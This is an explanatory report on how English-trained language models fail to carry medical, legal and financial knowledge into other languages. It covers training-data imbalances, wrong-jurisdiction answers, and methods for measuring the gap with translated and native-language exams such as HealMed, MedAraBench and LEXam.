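# How English-trained language models fail to carry specialised knowledge into other languages, and how to measure it

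## What it means for specialised knowledge to fail to cross languages

Large language models, the programs behind assistants such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, answer questions about medicine, law and money in dozens of languages. They learned most of that material from English text, much of it written by American courts, agencies and publishers. A model that answers a medical question correctly in English may get it wrong in Basque. It may also answer a legal question in fluent Turkish but describe the law of the wrong country.

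The transfer gap is the difference between what a model answers correctly in the language where it learned something (the source language) and what it answers correctly in another (the target language). A simple way to measure it is to ask the same questions in both languages and compare the scores. But the same scores can result from errors with quite different causes, which need different repairs.

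### How a model comes to know things

A language model has no knowledge before it is trained. In pretraining, its developers collect an enormous amount of text, split it into tokens and train the model to predict the next token. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), from Meta, describes pretraining this way. A token is a short string of characters, often a whole common word or a fragment of a rarer one. After each batch of predictions, the training procedure slightly adjusts the model's parameters, or weights, which are the billions of numbers that determine its output, to make the correct tokens more likely. The largest model in NVIDIA's current family, documented in *Nemotron 3 Ultra* (2026), has 550 billion parameters and was pretrained on 20 trillion tokens.

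Facts are stored in a language model's weights as a by-product of training. If "three weeks" often appears in passages about contesting a dismissal in Germany, the model becomes likely to produce "three weeks" when given a similar passage. Nobody enters the deadline in a database or labels it as German law for use in every language. The model's stored knowledge is whatever it can answer from its weights, without being given a document.

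Pretraining produces a base model, which continues text well but follows instructions poorly. Developers turn it into an assistant by fine-tuning it, a much shorter round of training on chosen examples such as questions with good answers. They usually add reinforcement learning, in which the model tries out answers and a scoring rule rewards the better ones. Fine-tuning and reinforcement learning together are called post-training. Continued pretraining instead trains a finished base model on a large amount of additional raw text, for example in another language.

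A tokenizer, the program that splits text into tokens, splits words more finely in some languages than in others. It typically builds its vocabulary from frequent strings, so words that were common in its training sample stay whole and others are split into several tokens. Fertility, the average number of tokens per word, measures this. The effect appears even within English. Nayeem and Rafiei (2026), in *How Does "English (US)" Become the Default?*, found that tokenizers generally encode American forms more compactly than their British counterparts. Differences in script, or writing system, also make words harder to match across languages. English and German both write "aspirin" with the same Latin letters, but Russian writes "аспирин" in Cyrillic, so the model has no shared spelling to use and must learn from context that the word means the same drug.

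### What the text is made of

Developers seldom publish a full count of their training text by language, and those who do count in different ways. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* reports that Meta's final training mix for Llama 3 was roughly 50% general knowledge, 25% mathematics and reasoning, 17% code and 8% text in languages other than English. The other 92% therefore included mathematics and code as well as English prose.

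When developers don't publish the mix of languages in their training data, outsiders can estimate it. In *Toward LLMs Beyond English-Centric Development*, Takase and Honda (2026) had models generate 100,000 sequences of 1,000 tokens each without a prompt, then used a language identifier to measure the mix of languages in the output, which they took as an estimate of the mix in the training data. They checked the method on two sizes of Llama 2, for which Meta had published the real distribution. The estimated and published rankings of languages correlated at 0.77 and 0.80, where 1 would mean an identical order. The estimates are good enough to show the imbalance between languages, but the correlations support the order of the languages better than any exact percentage, and most of the estimates come from small models in each family.

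Two other projects published firmer figures. *MrBERT* (2026) gives a complete token count for a multilingual encoder, a model that represents text for tasks such as search but does not generate it. *Apertus* (2025), developed in Switzerland, was designed to include 1,811 languages, far more than usual.

| Text | Language mix | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Common Crawl (public archive of web pages) | 43.0% English | sample by Takase and Honda |
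| GPT-3 (OpenAI, 2020) | 92.65% English | reported figure, cited by Nayeem and Rafiei |
| Llama 2 (Meta, 2023) | 89.7% English | reported figure, cited by Takase and Honda |
| Llama 3.1 (Meta, 2024) | 92.3% English | estimate by Takase and Honda |
| Gemma 3 (Google, 2025) | 74.9% English | estimate by Takase and Honda |
| Qwen 3 (Alibaba, 2025) | 73.4% English, 22.8% Chinese | estimate by Takase and Honda |
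| Apertus (2025) | about 40% non-English | developers' figure in *Apertus* |
| MrBERT (2026) | 67% English | token count in *MrBERT* |

Text on the web is unevenly distributed across languages, and the training data of most of these models is even more uneven. Russian makes up 9.8% of the Common Crawl sample but an estimated 0.4% of Llama 3.1's training data. MrBERT's corpus has about 6,500 English tokens for every Irish one. English, Chinese and Spanish are higher-resource languages, meaning they have plenty of digital text to train on, while Irish, Basque and Yoruba are lower-resource languages.

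Even when developers deliberately add more of another language, its share of the training data can remain small. *Nemotron 3 Nano* (2025) lists nineteen languages besides English in the training data for NVIDIA's model of that name, and multilingual data made up 5% of the mixture. *A Sovereign, Open-Source Foundation Model for German and English* (2026) describes a model whose developers started from that recipe and deliberately increased the share of German, which still made up only 7.2% of the main pretraining phase.

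The share of each language in the training data is unknown for the strongest models of late 2026. European law now requires every provider of a general-purpose model to publish a summary of its training content (European Commission, *General FAQ*). OpenAI's summary for GPT-6 Astra describes the data as "Multilingual, with strong English coverage", and Anthropic's for Claude Opus 5 (2026) names languages from English and Chinese down to Basque and Breton. Neither language description includes percentages. The AI Accountability Lab (AIAL), a research group that grades these summaries, had found 80 of them and listed 46 models without one in its *GPAI Training Transparency*. It gave both GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5 a D+ for usefulness. Outsiders can't easily reconstruct the mix either, because most providers mention Common Crawl without naming the version they used (AIAL, *Enforcement day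 is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing*, 2026). Llama's proportions therefore may not hold for today's best models.

Shares of general text don't show what the professional text contains. Law is the best-documented professional field. *Nemotron 3 Ultra* itemises NVIDIA's legal collection, which is heavily American. It includes the federal and Californian codes of regulations, New York opinions on judicial ethics, and 5.4 million summaries of court decisions from a US case-law archive. One set consists entirely of exercises on whether the parties to a lawsuit come from different US states. The main exceptions are Canadian tribunal decisions and a database of nationality laws around the world.

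Such a collection can also be used to train models for other languages. *Motif 3* (2026) reports that about 70% of the pretraining text for Motif 3, a model intended to be strong in Korean, comes from NVIDIA's public releases. A model can therefore be fluent in Korean but have learned much of its law from Californian sources. Developers can also choose legal texts from other places. The Swiss National AI Institute's *Public Summary of Training Content for General-Purpose AI models* (2026), which covers Apertus 1.5, lists a legal corpus from several jurisdictions and a set of Swiss court decisions.

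The evidence for medicine is less direct. Yeginbergen, Oronoz and Agerri (2026), in *Effects of Cross-lingual Evidence in Multilingual Medical Question Answering*, note that almost all curated databases of expert medical knowledge are in English. They also searched the web for material that might help with medical exam questions. Well-known sources such as Wikipedia and PubMed, the index of biomedical papers, supplied less than 20% of the English documents and less than 0.03% of the documents in the other languages. Pretraining draws on the same web, although search results are not training data.

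Finance is the least documented of the three. NVIDIA's description of its training data mixture lists a category for legal data but none for financial data. Company reports and tax guides are presumably mixed in with web pages and PDFs, and nobody has counted them by country.

English training data also favours American usage. Nayeem and Rafiei compared 1,813 matched pairs of American and British forms, such as spellings in -ize and -ise, across six pretraining corpora and 21 post-training datasets, and found that American forms were more common in every one. They made up 75% of the spelling variants in the web corpus C4 and 76% of all variants across the post-training data. Spelling only roughly indicates where a text comes from, and does not show which country's law it describes, but this imbalance makes it hard to treat "English" as a neutral label for the source of a model's knowledge.

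### Four ways to get the same question wrong

A Turkish-speaking warehouse worker in Germany who has just lost their job might ask a language model, in Turkish, how long an employee there has to challenge a dismissal. The correct answer is three weeks from receipt of the written notice, but the model might give a different one.

The model may never have learned the deadline, perhaps because its training text included too little German labour law. If so, it will fail in English as well as in German, and rewording the question will not help. It will need more training or a document that states the deadline.

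Alternatively, the model may have stored the fact but be unable to retrieve it in Turkish. It answers "three weeks" when asked about Germany in English but guesses when asked the same question in Turkish. This is unreachable knowledge, which is stored knowledge that a model uses in one language but fails to use in another. Something similar happens with skills. Takase and Honda gave Qwen3-32B, a 2025 model, school mathematics problems in Japanese. It solved 77.6% when the worked examples led it to reason in Japanese and 87.2% when they led it to reason in English. The questions were in Japanese both times, so an inability to read them cannot explain the whole difference.

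A third possibility is that the model misreads the question. It may answer "four weeks", which is Germany's basic statutory notice period, when the worker asked about something else. A clumsy translation in the test would have the same effect, but the evaluator would then be at fault.

Finally, the model may give the rule of another country. "One month, and you go to a mediator first" is the rule in Turkey. "180 days" is the basic American limit for taking a discrimination complaint to the federal agency that handles them. Both statements are true somewhere, so the error is hard for a lay reader to catch. *Which Institutional Frameworks Do Chatbots Assume?* (Wang and Suresh, 2026) collects reports of this failure from practice. Accountants in Canada have corrected AI advice that applied US tax rules to Canadian taxpayers, and a British guide warns that chatbots import foreign law and miss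 employment tribunal deadlines. A model's jurisdiction default is the country whose rules it applies when the question doesn't name one, and the paper's audit of seven models found that this default shifts with the language of the question. Language is a poor clue to jurisdiction because immigrants and international students often write in the language of one country while living under the rules of another.

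The causes can also combine. A model that never learned the German deadline may give the Turkish one instead. A single wrong answer rarely identifies its cause, since "one month" could come from Turkish law or be a guess. To find the cause, an evaluator has to change the language and the named country separately and see which change affects the answer.

### Knowledge that stops at the border

Ibuprofen blocks the same enzymes in every country. If a model explains this correctly in English but incorrectly in Turkish, it has failed to carry the knowledge into Turkish, and local differences cannot justify the error. For universal knowledge of this kind, a lower score in the target language is a real shortfall once the evaluator has ruled out errors in the test.

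There is good evidence that such shortfalls are common. *The Masked Advantage* (2026) reports tests of models in English and 13 local languages, using questions that do not depend on any culture. No model did better in any of the local languages than in English. The gap was smaller than average for French and Chinese, but it did not disappear.

A filing deadline is country-bound knowledge, which is true only within a particular jurisdiction (a country or region with its own binding rules). Suppose a test translates an American question about deadlines into German without naming the United States, and keeps the American answer key. A model that replies "three weeks", the correct deadline for a German employee, is marked wrong. A model that gives the American deadline in every language gets a perfect score and shows no transfer gap. Unless a country-bound question names the country it means,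 a lower score can reflect better behaviour and an equal score can hide a fault.

The two kinds of knowledge also seem to grow differently. Takase and Honda compared models of up to 32 billion parameters on Japanese tests. Scores on translated mathematics and general-knowledge questions rose with the total amount of training across all languages, while scores on questions about Japan rose with the amount of training on Japanese text. The trend lines explain only about 60% of the variation, so this is a tendency among models that differ in many other ways. But it suggests that making English-centred models bigger will not be enough to give them country-specific knowledge. The tests covered law only as one subject in a translated general-knowledge exam and gave it no separate score, so it is a reasonable but untested guess that knowledge of a country's law follows the same pattern as knowledge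 about Japan.

Professions combine knowledge that is the same everywhere with knowledge that depends on the country. A pharmacist needs to know which enzyme a drug blocks, and also whether local law allows its sale without a prescription. Finance includes both the mathematics of compound interest and each country's rules for taxing it. A test labelled "medicine" or "finance" will usually cover both kinds of knowledge, so a single average score doesn't show how well a model does on each.

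Developers tend to publish results on English tests, and readers can easily mistake a high score for competence in the subject as a whole. In a side experiment, NVIDIA took a partly pretrained version of Nemotron 3 Nano and trained it on another 100 billion tokens with its legal collection mixed in. The model's average accuracy on LegalBench, an English-language test of legal reasoning, rose from 64.6 to 74.7. The gain is real, but the legal data and the test are both largely American, so it is very little evidence of how well the model would serve a law firm in Seoul or Ankara. Medicine has a similar problem. In *Toward Global Large Language Models in Medicine*, Yang, Li and colleagues (2026) tested 56 models in 12 languages and found that on questions first written in English, performance in most of the other languages, including higher-resource ones, lagged significantly behind English.

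## Asking the same professional questions in several languages

To compare a model's scores in two languages, evaluators need parallel questions, meaning the same questions in each language. They nearly always translate an existing set, because no medical board writes one exam in both English and Zulu. The topic, the difficulty and the correct answer stay the same in every version, so any difference in the scores should come from the language. The best professional tests of this kind are medical, because medicine has large public collections of exam questions and most of the answers hold in every country.

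### From an English exam to a parallel test

When first choosing the questions, the evaluator has to drop any whose correct answer changes from one country to another, and drop them from every language. Han, Zhang and colleagues (2026) followed this rule in *MuBench*, a general test in 61 languages. They used a language model to flag translated items whose answers might depend on culture, and when they dropped an item in Thai, they also dropped it in English. Otherwise the two versions would contain slightly different questions, and a difference in scores could reflect the questions as well as the language.

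Yang and colleagues used machine translation for the questions in GlobMed-Bench, their test of 56 models. They first looked up each question's medical terms in a dictionary of about 350,000 translated pairs. A language model then drafted a translation from the question and those terms, and two further steps criticised and then rewrote the draft. The dictionary covered eight languages, including French, Japanese and Korean, but none of the four African languages in the test, for which a translator is most likely to lack the right term.

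Bilingual experts should then correct the translations. For *HealMed*, Chen, Gao and colleagues (2026) recruited 23 physicians and other medical experts to build a test in nine languages. One expert scored and corrected each translation, and a second scored it independently and checked the corrections. The project took two years.

Few teams have the resources for that, and some use language models as reviewers instead. For *Benchmarking and Adapting LLMs for English–Swedish Medical Question Answering* (Molavi, Su and colleagues, 2026), GPT-5.4 translated 10,363 medical questions into Swedish. Models from three other families then searched the drafts for errors and checked the terms against Swedish medical reference lists. In 624 questions, about 6%, they confirmed an error but accepted no correction. The team excluded those questions in both languages, along with six damaged ones, and reported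 results on the remaining 9,733.

Every model then answers every version under the same conditions, and the choice of conditions affects the gap. Yang and colleagues wrote their instructions in the language of the question, so a model answering in Yoruba received only Yoruba text. *Cross-Lingual Empirical Evaluation of Large Language Models for Arabic Medical Tasks* (Abouzahir, Ma and colleagues, 2026) put English instructions before Arabic questions, because Arabic instructions had given lower and less stable scores in trials. Both choices are defensible, but scores from the first also depend on how well a model follows instructions in the target language, a factor that English instructions largely remove.

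Many current models can either answer at once or write out their reasoning first, and this choice matters even more. Molavi and colleagues ran six open models both ways, and the average loss in Swedish fell from 6.2 points without reasoning to 1.7 points with it. The largest loss without reasoning was 12.4 points, for a model with 3 billion parameters, while no model lost more than 2.7 points with reasoning. A published gap is therefore hard to interpret unless the evaluator also says whether the model used reasoning.

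### What a 7-point gap is made of

Three measures are useful for the last step, comparing the answers. Accuracy is the share of questions a model answers correctly in one language. The gap is its accuracy in English minus its accuracy in the target language. The overlap is the share of the questions it answered correctly in English that it also answered correctly in the target language. Total scores are enough to calculate accuracy and the gap, but calculating the overlap requires the result for each question in both languages.

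*Bridging the English-Arabic Medical Knowledge Gap* (2026) reports results for Mistral-Small-3.2-24B, an open model from 2025, on MedAraBench, a collection of Arabic medical exam questions. The model answered 57.8% of the questions correctly in English and 50.8% in Arabic. Of the questions it got right in English, it got 29.6% wrong in Arabic, so the overlap, the share it got right in both languages, is 70.4%.

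The model got 17.1% of all the questions right only in English (29.6% of 57.8%), which leaves 40.7% right in both languages. Subtracting this from the Arabic score of 50.8% gives 10.1% right only in Arabic. The remaining 32.1% were wrong in both.

| | Right in Arabic | Wrong in Arabic | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right in English | 40.7% | 17.1% | 57.8% |
| Wrong in English | 10.1% | 32.1% | 42.2% |
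| Total | 50.8% | 49.2% | 100% |

The 7.0-point gap is the net result of losing correct answers on 17.1% of the questions and gaining them on 10.1% when the language changed, so the result differed between languages on 27.2% of the questions. Another model could have the same gap by losing 7% and gaining nothing. The two models would look identical in a table of scores, but the first would be much less predictable for someone who switches between languages.

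The same two cells show whether a gap could be due to chance. McNemar's test, which Molavi and colleagues also used, counts only the questions answered correctly in one language but not the other. If the language made no difference, each of these questions would be equally likely to fall in either cell. With *b* questions right only in English and *c* right only in Arabic, the test statistic is (*b* − *c*)² / (*b* + *c*), and a value above 3.84 would arise by chance less than 5% of the time.

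MedAraBench has 4,989 test questions, so *b* is about 854 and *c* about 504. The statistic is about 90, which practically rules out chance, and a 95% confidence interval for the gap runs from about 5.6 to 8.4 points. With only 75 questions, the same percentages would give about 13 losses and 8 gains, and the statistic would be about 1.2, too small to distinguish the gap from chance.

Guessing makes the individual changes harder to interpret. The questions have four or more options, and random guessing scores about 24%. Suppose the model either knows an answer or picks at random. To score 57.8% in English, it would have to know 44.5% of the answers and guess another 13.3% correctly. If it guessed again in Arabic, it would miss about three quarters of the questions it had guessed correctly in English. About 10.1% of all its answers would then change from right to wrong even though the model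 had lost no knowledge, and an equal share would change from wrong to right.

That is almost exactly the share the model got right only in Arabic. Luck could explain all of those questions, along with more than half of the 17.1% it got right only in English. *Bridging the English-Arabic Medical Knowledge Gap* treats the 29.6% as knowledge the model demonstrably has but fails to use in Arabic, and supports this with probes of the model's internal layers. The scores alone don't support a figure that high. However, models don't guess at random, and they may lean towards the same option in both languages, which would reduce the role of luck. An evaluator can estimate that role by rewording the English questions, or shuffling their options, and counting how many results change.

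The MedAraBench questions come from Arabic exams, and Google Translate produced the English version. Any translation errors would tend to lower the English score, so the true gap may be somewhat larger than 7 points. The gap also varies between models. Abouzahir and colleagues ran six models on the same two sets of questions and found gaps from 0.5 points for DeepSeek-V3.2, released in late 2025, to 19.6 points for Med42-70B, a medical model from 2024.

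Questions that a model gets wrong in both languages can also be informative. Han and colleagues measure consistency, the share of questions on which a model picks the same option in two languages, whether or not it is correct. A model that picks the same wrong option in English and Arabic may be drawing on the same false information in both, while one that picks different wrong options may be guessing. Consistency rises with accuracy, because two correct answers always match, so the team divides it by the model's average accuracy in the two languages before comparing language pairs. In their tests, this adjusted consistency was highest within language families, and Croatian and Serbian matched almost perfectly.

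### How large the gaps are in medicine

*HealMed*, published in August 2026, is the most carefully translated of the large medical tests. It contains 1,000 items in each of nine languages: English, German, Spanish, Portuguese, Japanese, Chinese, Thai, Swahili and Zulu. In each language, 300 items are multiple-choice exam questions, 300 give two medical statements and ask how they are related (for example, whether the second follows from the first or contradicts it), and 400 require a written answer.

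The team ran 14 models on the first 600 items. Five were proprietary, including GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.8 and Claude Sonnet 5 from the first half of 2026. Six were general open models or versions of them, and three were open medical models. Some of the open models date from 2024, and the 14 include none of the strongest models of late 2026.

Average accuracy was lower in all eight translated languages than in English. The loss was 2.1 to 3.8 points in German, Spanish and Portuguese, about 6 in Japanese, Chinese and Thai, 15.4 in Swahili and 28.9 in Zulu. These are averages across models, and the losses calculated from the full results differ greatly from one model to another.

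| Points lost from English | German | Thai | Swahili | Zulu |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average of 14 models | 3.8 | 5.9 | 15.4 | 28.9 |
| GPT-5.4 | −0.1 | 0.7 | 1.6 | 5.7 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 2.9 | 2.4 | 3.9 | 7.8 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 3.0 | 5.6 | 4.1 | 10.2 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 1.1 | 3.4 | 3.7 | 13.2 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 1.3 | 5.3 | 9.4 | 21.0 |
| MedGemma 27B (medical) | 10.0 | 8.7 | 16.2 | 35.9 |
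| Qwen2.5-72B | 1.9 | 6.6 | 31.7 | 51.3 |

Small differences in the table mean little, because each multiple-choice set has only 75 questions, so a single answer moves its score by 1.3 points, and each model answered the questions only once. The large differences are much too big to explain this way.

*HealMed* also compares each model's average accuracy in the six higher-resource languages with its average in Thai, Swahili and Zulu. The difference was 1.9 to 5.5 points for the five proprietary models and 13.6 to 20.8 points for the medical models, so specialising in medicine did not close the gap. Overall accuracy did not reliably indicate the size of the gap either. Gemma 3 27B and Qwen2.5-72B both averaged about 65% across all nine languages, but the difference was 9.7 points for Gemma and 26.8 for Qwen.

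The grouping makes the proprietary models' losses in lower-resource languages look smaller, because it includes Thai, where the average loss was about the same as in Japanese. In Zulu alone, which is the relevant result for a clinic in KwaZulu-Natal, the five proprietary models lost between 5.7 and 13.2 points.

Missing medical knowledge can't explain some of the very low Zulu scores. With its reasoning switched off, Qwen3-32B answered only one of 75 questions correctly (1.3%) on one set of Zulu exam questions, while random guessing would have got at least about 15 right. The test required a single capital letter and limited output to 32 tokens. The model probably failed to answer in that form, and the scoring counted each failure as a medical error. Evaluators should count unusable answers separately, because a model that can't follow instructions in Zulu needs a different fix from one that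 lacks medical knowledge.

Written answers showed a similar pattern. Ten of the models answered the 400 open questions, and GPT-5.5 graded their answers from 1 to 5. The average score was 0.94 points lower in Swahili and 1.26 points lower in Zulu than in English, though the scores of GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3 Flash held steady. The grader flagged faulty medical terminology in 64.2% of the Zulu answers, and the wrong language or confusing mixtures of languages in 30.9%. A multiple-choice test would miss these faults, since a model can choose the correct option without being able to explain it in Zulu.

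GlobMed-Bench, by Yang and colleagues, tests many more models but had less checking by experts. It has 9,670 questions in 12 languages, including Wolof and Yoruba. Each model answered every question five times, producing more than 32 million responses in total. Gemini 2.5 Flash, a 2025 model, had the highest overall accuracy, at 77.25%. Yang and colleagues also trained small multilingual models on their own data, and these models improved greatly in the African languages.

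GlobMed-Bench and *HealMed* share source material. Both draw their multiple-choice and statement questions from the same six collections, and for seven languages *HealMed*'s experts revised machine translations from the GlobMed project. Both tests find that models do much worse in Swahili and Zulu, which is reassuring about the scoring but is weaker evidence than the same result from two separately written tests.

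Unlike most parallel tests, GlobMed-Bench can compare results on questions first written in different languages. Four of its six collections began in English and two in Spanish, as exams for health professionals in Spain. On the English collections, scores lagged behind English in many languages, including higher-resource ones. The differences among higher-resource languages were notably smaller on the Spanish collections, with Spanish as the reference.

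Translation may explain part of this. On the English collections, English benefits both because models have been trained on more medical text in it and because only the English questions are originals. On the Spanish collections, the originals are in Spanish and the English questions are translations. The smaller differences suggest that some of English's apparent advantage over French or German comes from comparing original questions with translated ones. The content of the exams may also matter, since questions written in Spain may suit the models differently.

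Scores in Swahili, Wolof, Yoruba and Zulu were far lower than in the other languages on both kinds of collection. Changing the reference language doesn't show how much of the gap is due to translation, because the questions in these four languages are translations either way.

The significance tests in GlobMed-Bench also need careful interpretation. Yang and colleagues paired the results of whole runs, whereas McNemar's test pairs the answers to single questions. Five runs on the same questions can show that a gap recurs each time, but they are weaker evidence of whether it would appear on new questions, which is usually what a hospital wants to know.

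### When the test is at fault

A bad translation can make a question impossible to answer. *Bridging Language Barriers in Healthcare* (2025) compares machine translations of a question about which size of cannula, a tube inserted into a vein, to use for a rapid blood transfusion. One older system called the cannula a "bottle" and gave the sizes as "18 Gg.", "20 Gs." and "22 Gig." Another changed the question to ask for the cannula's volume. A doctor might work out what the first version meant, but a wrong answer to it would be poor evidence of a lack of medical knowledge.

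Current translation systems rarely fail so badly. The experts in *HealMed* rated the machine translations 4.72 out of 5 for accuracy on average and changed 4.8% of the words. The team ran all 14 models on both the raw and the revised translations, with the unchanged English questions as a control. After adjusting for the control, the mean absolute shift in scores was 4.9 points in Thai, 3.8 in Swahili and 5.8 in Zulu. Revision raised some scores and lowered others, so correcting a translation does not reliably shrink the gap.

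Part of that movement may be noise. The experts changed only 1.1% of the words in Zulu, where scores moved most, and 12.1% in German, where they moved less, though some of the German changes only repaired formatting. A few corrections to crucial words could have large effects. But the models' answers also varied randomly, and with only 75 or 150 questions per set, scores would have moved a little even if nobody had changed a word. The average shift in the English control was 0.2 points, but rises and falls cancel out in that average, so it doesn't show how far scores typically move between runs. A difference of 3 or 4 points on a small translated test may therefore come from the test itself.

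An accurately translated question can still use units that professionals in the target language don't use. American laboratories report blood glucose in milligrams per decilitre, while Swedish and British ones use millimoles per litre. A fasting value of 126 mg/dL, the usual threshold for diabetes, is 7.0 mmol/L. The translation prompt in *MMLU-ProX* (2025), a multilingual version of a general-knowledge exam, includes instructions to keep numerical values unchanged and leave dollar signs in place. A Swedish question made this way would still contain "126 mg/dL", which few Swedish doctors would write.

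Keeping American units in a Swedish question can bias the result in either direction. A model that learned the Swedish diabetes threshold as 7.0 mmol/L may not recognise 126 mg/dL, and so appear to know less in Swedish than it does. Or the American number may help it recall the English passage where it learned the fact, and so make it perform better than it would with a real Swedish patient record. Converting the units makes the question more natural but no longer strictly identical to the English one. The worst translation error is to change the unit but keep the number, because a glucose level of 126 mmol/L is far beyond any ordinary case of diabetes.

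Translated grading criteria can also mark down correct answers if they were written for another country. *JHealthBench-L* (Hisada, Orimo and colleagues, 2026) took 79 conversations from HealthBench, a test in which physicians wrote grading criteria for each case, and compared a plain Japanese translation of the criteria with a version that Japanese physicians had adapted. One case, about acute chest pain, came from Brazil, and its translated criteria required the Brazilian emergency numbers. Claude Opus 5.5 correctly told the Japanese user to call 119, and its answer scored 0.51 under the translated criteria and 0.84 under the adapted ones. None of the 54 answers from 18 models met the translated criterion about calling an ambulance, while 48 met the Japanese one.

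The problem was barely visible in the overall results. The average score rose by only 0.027 on a scale from 0 to 1, and the two rankings of the models correlated at 0.82, where 1 would mean an identical order. But when the team graded identical answers under both versions, 17.7% of the verdicts on reworded criteria changed, compared with 7.3% on criteria whose wording stayed the same. The second figure measures the grader's own inconsistency. A translated test may therefore be good enough to rank models roughly but still misgrade many individual answers.

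Written answers add another source of error because a language model usually grades them. *HealMed* tested five open models on machine-translated and expert-revised versions of the open questions. Scores were lower on the revised version in 18 of 24 combinations of language and question set. *HealMed* suggests that GPT-5.5, the grader, may be better suited to the literal wording of machine translation than to natural phrasing. However, the differences were only about a tenth of a point on the five-point scale, and the revised questions may have been harder for the models.

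Direct comparison with physicians gave stronger evidence. Physicians and GPT-5.5 scored the same 45 answers in each of three languages. Their average scores were almost identical in Thai, but GPT-5.5's average was 0.44 points lower than the physicians' in Chinese and 0.76 lower in Japanese. A concordance coefficient, where 1 means perfect agreement, was 0.77 in Thai, 0.56 in Chinese and 0.11 in Japanese.

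An error of that size can obscure the differences between languages. Average scores for written answers in the other higher-resource languages, including Japanese, were only 0.09 to 0.27 points below English. The grader's disagreement with Japanese experts was several times larger, and without a similar check in English, we can't tell how much of it is specific to Japanese. No experts checked the grader in Swahili or Zulu, where the reported losses were greatest. Those losses are probably real, since the multiple-choice scores also fell, but the estimates of their size depend on a grader untested in those languages.

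*Challenges and Recommendations for LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) reviews 33 papers that use language models as graders across several languages or in lower-resource ones. It finds inconsistent results, too much trust in the graders, and many studies that rely on a single grading model. Automatic grading is most tempting in lower-resource languages because experts are hard to find, but the grader is also likely to be weakest in those languages.

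Narrower grading tasks seem to work better. Hisada and colleagues had graders judge Japanese answers against one criterion at a time. They tested nine grader set-ups against verdicts physicians had agreed on after discussion, and all nine matched those verdicts more closely than individual physicians matched each other. *Bridging the English-Arabic Medical Knowledge Gap* reports a correlation of 0.98 between GPT-5.2's grades and human ones on 100 short Arabic answers. Checks like these need a few physicians and a modest sample of answers, but a good result in Japanese or Arabic doesn't show that the same grader is reliable in Zulu.

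## Testing with exams written in the target language

A translated exam covers only what the English exam covers, so a Swedish version of an American medical exam contains nothing about Swedish prescribing rules. Native questions are those first written in the target language, for example for a licensing exam, a university course or a citizenship test. They cover local institutions as well as general knowledge, in the terms and units that people in the country use. They also avoid translation errors, which can affect scores even when the translation is good. In HealMed, revising the machine translations changed scores by several points in some languages.

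The drawback of exams written in the target language is that their questions have no English equivalents. Suppose a model scores 70% on an English exam and 60% on a separate German one. The ten-point gap could reflect the effect of the language, a difference in difficulty between the exams, or both, and an evaluator can't tell which from the two scores alone. Results from human candidates would help, because the evaluator could allow for an exam that people also found harder, but they are often confidential. Fan, Ni and colleagues (2025), in *LEXAM*, built a test from 340 Swiss law exams but could not get the students' results.

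### When the English and German questions differ

LEXam contains 7,537 questions in English and German from exams at the University of Zurich between 2016 and 2023. One experiment used 385 multiple-choice questions, each with five legal statements to judge. Each option gave a different combination of verdicts on the statements, and the experiment presented each question with 4, 8, 16 or 32 options. Gemini 2.5 Pro, a 2025 model, had the highest accuracy of the seven models tested.

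| Gemini 2.5 Pro | English | German | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 options | 75.2% | 64.9% | 10.3 points |
| 32 options | 49.6% | 27.6% | 22.0 points |

The English and German questions come from different exams, so the large gap in scores, which doubles on the harder test, may not be due to language alone. The team chose not to translate the questions because a translation might have changed their legal meaning. In an appendix to the paper, they still treat the gap as a reason to improve multilingual training.

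The English questions almost certainly all come from one course, an introduction to Swiss law, while the German ones come from courses on subjects such as tax, juvenile justice and white-collar crime. The introductory course supplied 137 of the 385 questions, or 35.6%, which is exactly the share of questions in English. LEXam classes that course as interdisciplinary, and Gemini's scores on interdisciplinary questions are identical to its scores on English ones. A German-speaking student would probably also do better on the introductory questions than on the others.

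The wider difference with 32 options could also arise without a special weakness in German. Five true-or-false statements have 2⁵ = 32 possible combinations, so with 32 options the model has to judge all five correctly. With four options, it can often rule out the wrong ones after judging only two or three statements. If a model judges each statement correctly with probability *p*, independently of the others, it gets *p*⁵ of the 32-option questions right. A score of 49.6% then corresponds to a *p* of about 87%, and 27.6% to about 77%, so a difference of about ten points per statement becomes 22 points per question.

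LEXam's open questions have a similar problem. Models scored higher in English on these too, but only 9 of the 436 English questions in the test set concern Swiss law, compared with 1,587 of the 2,105 German ones, and models did better on international law than on Swiss law. Fan and colleagues note that the lower German scores on the open questions could come from the language, the jurisdiction or both, and that separating the causes would take high-quality legal translation. Later papers can easily omit this caveat. *Evaluating the Limits of Large Language Models in Multilingual Legal Reasoning* (Ioannou, Shiamishis and colleagues, 2025), for example, cites LEXam as showing significant performance gaps and the challenges of multilingual legal understanding.

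LEXam works well for comparing models because they all answer the same questions. On questions with 16 options, where guessing scores about 6%, GPT-5.2 (late 2025) and Claude Sonnet 4.6 (early 2026) both scored about 52%. Llama 3.3 70B scored 26%. Apertus-70B, a Swiss model, scored 12%, even though about 40% of its training text was not in English.

### Can a translated exam stand in for a native one?

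An evaluator who only wants to choose between models needs their ranking, not the size of the language gap. A translated exam is enough for this if it ranks the models in the same order as a native exam, and it is much easier to produce in many languages. *Gold vs. Translation* (Thellmann, Stadler and colleagues, 2026) tested whether the rankings match, using 29 open models with about 0.4 to 123 billion parameters. None of them was among the strongest models of 2026.

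The translated exam was MMLU, an English multiple-choice test in 57 subjects, including law and medicine, which the translation service DeepL had put into five Nordic and Baltic languages. The team compared each model's score on it with its score on a native test in the same language, in seven pairings:

- Skolprov has 545 Swedish questions, of which 340 come from licensing exams for physicians, dentists, audiologists and pharmacists. The others come from a mathematics and physics test and the university entrance exam.
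- Exam-ET consists of Estonian school exams.
- INCLUDE is an international collection of regional exam questions in their original languages. The study used its Estonian and Lithuanian parts as separate tests.
- DanishCitizenTest comes from the exams for Danish citizenship and residence.
- NRK-Quiz comes from Norway's public broadcaster.
- SwedishFacts contains questions about Swedish people and events. It is the only one of the seven that requires a written answer instead of a choice between options.

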